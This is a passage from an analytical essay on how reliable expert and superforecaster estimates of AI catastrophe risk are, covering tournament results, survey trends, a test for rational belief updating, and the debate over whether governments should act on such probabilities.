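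Waiting until 2100 may not settle the matter either. The superforecasters gave a 97.9% chance of no catastrophe by then and the experts gave 88%, so reaching 2100 without one would favour the superforecasters' estimate by only 1.11 to 1.

For questions that ran past 2030, the organizers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The people who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%. But that top fifth of experts was only five people, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other's answers, so the lower estimates may not mean that better judges see less danger. Hadshar suggests the superforecasters may simply be a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

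The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them were about AI progress, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
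| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts, and overestimated progress in green technology. In 2024, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts were more optimistic in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

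The institute also checked whether people who did well on the resolved questions had different views about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so the tournament's track record so far gives no reason to favor either the low or the high estimates.

### Faster progress than almost anyone expected

More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

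Todd had joined the institute's forecasting panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in August 2025. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers had answered a survey, and their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

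Some forecasts were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there have been none. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in another survey were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The one clear miss was again too low, at 62% on a cybersecurity test where AI scored 82%.

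Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and the slower one before it. He was in effect discounting an uncertain estimate by shrinking it toward a prior, which made his forecasts worse because the faster trend continued.

None of this shows whether a forecast of catastrophe was accurate. An AI system can solve a famous problem without showing whether a more powerful one would turn against people. The superforecasters could have misjudged how fast AI would advance and still be right that it would be safe.

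A survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much the first error matters to the second. Participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI, meaning here AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with 0.225% without that assumption, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who held both median estimates and became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 would roughly quadruple their estimate of extinction risk, but it would still be half the experts' original figure. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what would happen after AGI arrived, which no benchmark has tested.

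Faster progress could raise the estimate further if AGI would be more dangerous in 2030 than in 2065, since people would have less time to prepare. But if very capable systems behaved well for years, even a forecaster who expects rapid progress might reasonably become less worried.

### Have the estimates risen?

Several individuals have raised their estimates. Carlsmith raised the 5% estimate from the 2021 report to more than 10% in a note added in May 2022. Two of the superforecasters in the study by McCaslin and colleagues roughly quadrupled their estimates within a year. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

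These cases are a poor sample, because researchers who become more worried are more likely to announce it and make the news than those who become slightly less worried. Other recent estimates have no earlier figure to compare them with, so they don't show whether the researcher's estimate has gone up or down. For example, Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone.

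Large surveys of AI researchers show much less movement. The research group AI Impacts found a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, in 2016 and again in 2022. In 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was again 5% on three of its four questions about such outcomes and 10% on the fourth. Yet between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. If most researchers thought earlier arrival made AI much more dangerous, the median risk should have risen too.

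But the median can hide changes among people who are well above or below it, and survey answers are not always well thought out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. That is 69 years later than their date for every task, although doing every task would seem to include doing every occupation. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

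Comparing different groups at different times is even less reliable. Before the Harvard event in 2026, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in 2023. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap partly to who chose to attend and partly to differences in answer format and wording. The threefold difference mostly reflects the audience rather than a rise in estimates over those three years.

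Experts on the newest panel, which Todd joined, disagree widely even about AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at about 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less. Those closer to 30% now have a reason to revise their views about AI, but the result is better evidence about its abilities than about its goals.

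### Testing beliefs that nobody can check

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin 2021) describes a test that compares how much a person's probability moves with how much more certain the person becomes. The test can be used before the outcome is known.

Let p be today's probability and q a later one. The movement is (q − p)², and the uncertainty in a probability p is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If p is the average of the values q might take, as it should be for someone who expects to reason well, then

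average movement = E[q²] − p² = average fall in uncertainty

The funder's 5% estimate satisfies this. Whether it moves to 1% or 9%, the movement is 0.04², or 0.0016. The uncertainty starts at 0.0475 and averages 0.0459 afterwards, a fall of 0.0016.

Someone whose beliefs move more than this on average may be overreacting to news or giving noisy answers, while someone whose beliefs move less may be underreacting. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to changes in probability estimates from individuals, algorithms and markets.

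The test also limits how long a probability can stay fragile. Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so the expected total movement of a 5% estimate is at most 0.0475, however long its holder keeps learning. Moving four points every week would reach that limit in about 30 weeks. An author whose figure has jumped between 3% and 7% every week for three years, without getting closer to an answer, is probably reporting noise. They would do better to average their answers than to act on the latest one.

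A single revision is very weak evidence, however, because the rule applies only to averages. Carlsmith's move from 5% to 10% produced 0.0025 of movement while the uncertainty rose from 0.0475 to 0.09, which looks like a large violation. If another equally informed person had gone from 5% to zero, the two revisions together would have satisfied the rule exactly.

To run the test on AI catastrophe, researchers would need to ask the same people the same question, with the same end date, many times. They would also need to cover many separate risks, because people who follow the AI industry hear much the same news. If a surprising breakthrough makes a thousand of them more worried, that is closer to one surprise than to a thousand. Surveys that recruit new respondents each time can't provide repeated answers from the same people. A panel that keeps returning to the same experts could, if it regularly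 asked about catastrophe, but it would still be following only one AI industry.

Even with ideal data, the test couldn't show whether the estimates were too high. Someone who always says 1% passes perfectly, and so does someone who always says 70%, because neither estimate moves or becomes more certain. A long series of rises would suggest that people had started too low, at least by their own later standards, but they could also all have reacted correctly to the same bad news.

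### Too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 against governments using these probabilities, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes the public an explanation, and a number that nobody can justify doesn't provide one. They didn't object to companies or other private decision-makers using them.

They consider three ways to justify a forecast to a sceptic. The first is past cases, but they think the proposed comparisons, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. The second is theory, which can help when the system is physical. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often larger ones occur and how large an asteroid must be to cause a global disaster. There is no comparable theory of how AI and its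 governance will develop. The third is the forecaster's own judgment, which a good track record might support.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't help here, because overestimates of rare events hardly affect a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

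Those totals assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both scores in much the same way, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true chance below 1%, so a contest limited to rare events could reveal the second forecaster's errors with far fewer questions. But those events would have to happen often enough to test the forecasts, as floods and bank failures do, and skill at predicting them might not carry over to AI.

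The essay then gives several reasons to suspect that estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. In AI safety circles, a high estimate can be a way to show commitment. Forecasting also attracts people who already worry about existential risk. These biases are plausible, but selection can also work the other way. People who expect AI to kill everyone have a good reason not to build it, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

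Another reason they give is that the logarithmic scoring rule encourages unsure forecasters to report the higher end of their range, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. But they explain in a footnote that the best answer under such a rule is the mean. For someone torn equally between 1% and 9%, that is 5%, which is also the right number for a one-off decision. The incentive is therefore no reason to discount the estimates.

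Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive and leave them out, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict AI. Their argument therefore depends on who bears that burden, and they don't try to measure whether the estimates are too high on balance.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* kept the same general approach, recommending that governments build resilience and treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restated the essay's thesis and explained why they see little middle ground between it and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. If they are right that the two views are alternatives, someone unsure which to believe has to weigh the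 risk under each.

Critics made similar complaints about unsupported numbers in 2026, after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggested that people who find the subject too complicated just make up a number. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the figure sounded scientific but had no data behind it. Shendruk's article also changed "within the next decade" to "by 2030", an example of how easily an estimate can be distorted when people repeat it.

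### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Calling a risk "negligible" is a forecast, and so is saying that restrictions on AI would increase the danger, though neither includes a number. Hickman also thinks it is useful that estimates change. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate reached 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some newspapers were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example supports tracking a changing estimate, but the forecasters learned within three months whether they were right.

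Stating a risk as a number can also expose mistakes that words would hide, as one of Hickman's examples happens to show. A sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the risk to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already adds one in 100,000 to the current risk estimate, so the sceptic's figure is at least ten times too low by their own account. They could not have discovered this if they had said only that the risk was "tiny".

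Several readers of AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that published the essay, replied that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. One asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restricting AI would probably make the risk worse if nobody can estimate it. Another pointed out that preparing for one possible future often leaves us less prepared for another, so any choice of priorities reflects a view about which is more likely. A third answered that restrictions could have enormous downsides, which also belong in the comparison.

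One of the readers multiplied the chances of five steps to get 1%, then lowered his estimate to about 1 in 10,000 because the argument resembled the beliefs of doomsday cults and because detailed predictions about the distant future usually fail. He stated this discount openly, but it is very large, about a hundredfold. Another reader replied that anyone can list biases in either direction. People had to study the evidence, not the psychology of those who were worried, to find out whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

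### Ignoring the number or choosing for the whole range

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of possible risks and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. These two conditions can conflict. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost a country $1,000 billion, and its government can choose one of three policies. The invented figures below show each policy's net benefit, in billions of dollars, at three levels of risk.

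| Policy | Cost or side benefit | Share of risk removed | Risk 0.1% | Risk 1% | Risk 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security rules that are useful anyway | Gains 2 | 10% | 2.1 | 3 | 12 |
| Preparing limits for use if warning signs appear | Costs 4 | 40% | −3.6 | 0 | 36 |
| Strict limits now | Costs 20 | 60% | −19.4 | −14 | 40 |

Only the security rules help if the risk is negligible, so a government that requires a policy to help even then will choose them whatever the real risk is. A government that used an effective probability below 2% would make the same choice, so in this example setting the probability estimate aside has the same effect as acting on a low one.

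A government could instead choose the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available policy. The security rules could fall short by $28 billion, if the risk is 10%, and strict limits by $21.5 billion, if the risk is 0.1%. Preparing limits in advance would never fall short by more than $5.7 billion, although it loses money if the risk is negligible. It also has the highest expected value for a government that puts the risk between 2% and 8%.

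This approach needs less precision than estimating a single probability, but it still depends on which risks the government takes seriously. If nobody could defend a figure above 1%, the security rules would be best across the whole range. The government would also have to explain why the range included 10% but not 50%.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a democracy should demand stronger evidence before it restricts people than before it passes useful security rules. That is a reasonable principle for choosing policies, but it gives no reason to believe that catastrophe is less likely.

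A low estimate can also depend on the policy that it seems to make unnecessary. One reader of the newsletter pointed out that if we were sure to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be a bad reason to stop deflecting them. In the 2022 tournament, some teams argued that AI risk was low because governments would regulate AI successfully and people would refuse to give it control of critical systems. If a government decided not to regulate because the superforecasters' estimate was only 0.38%, it would remove part of the basis for that estimate.

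A low probability also doesn't necessarily mean doing little. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did this even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Hadshar suggests that they may have thought work on AI risk was underfunded.

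The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute without settling on a probability of extinction. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he explains that he joined because the stakes were high and he didn't know how worried to be. He calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He doesn't need to know the probability to calculate this, but a reduction of that size is possible only if the probability is at least 0.1%. Mathematicians would have to remove one five-hundredth of the risk if it were Irving's 50%, and more than a quarter of it if it were the superforecasters' 0.38%.
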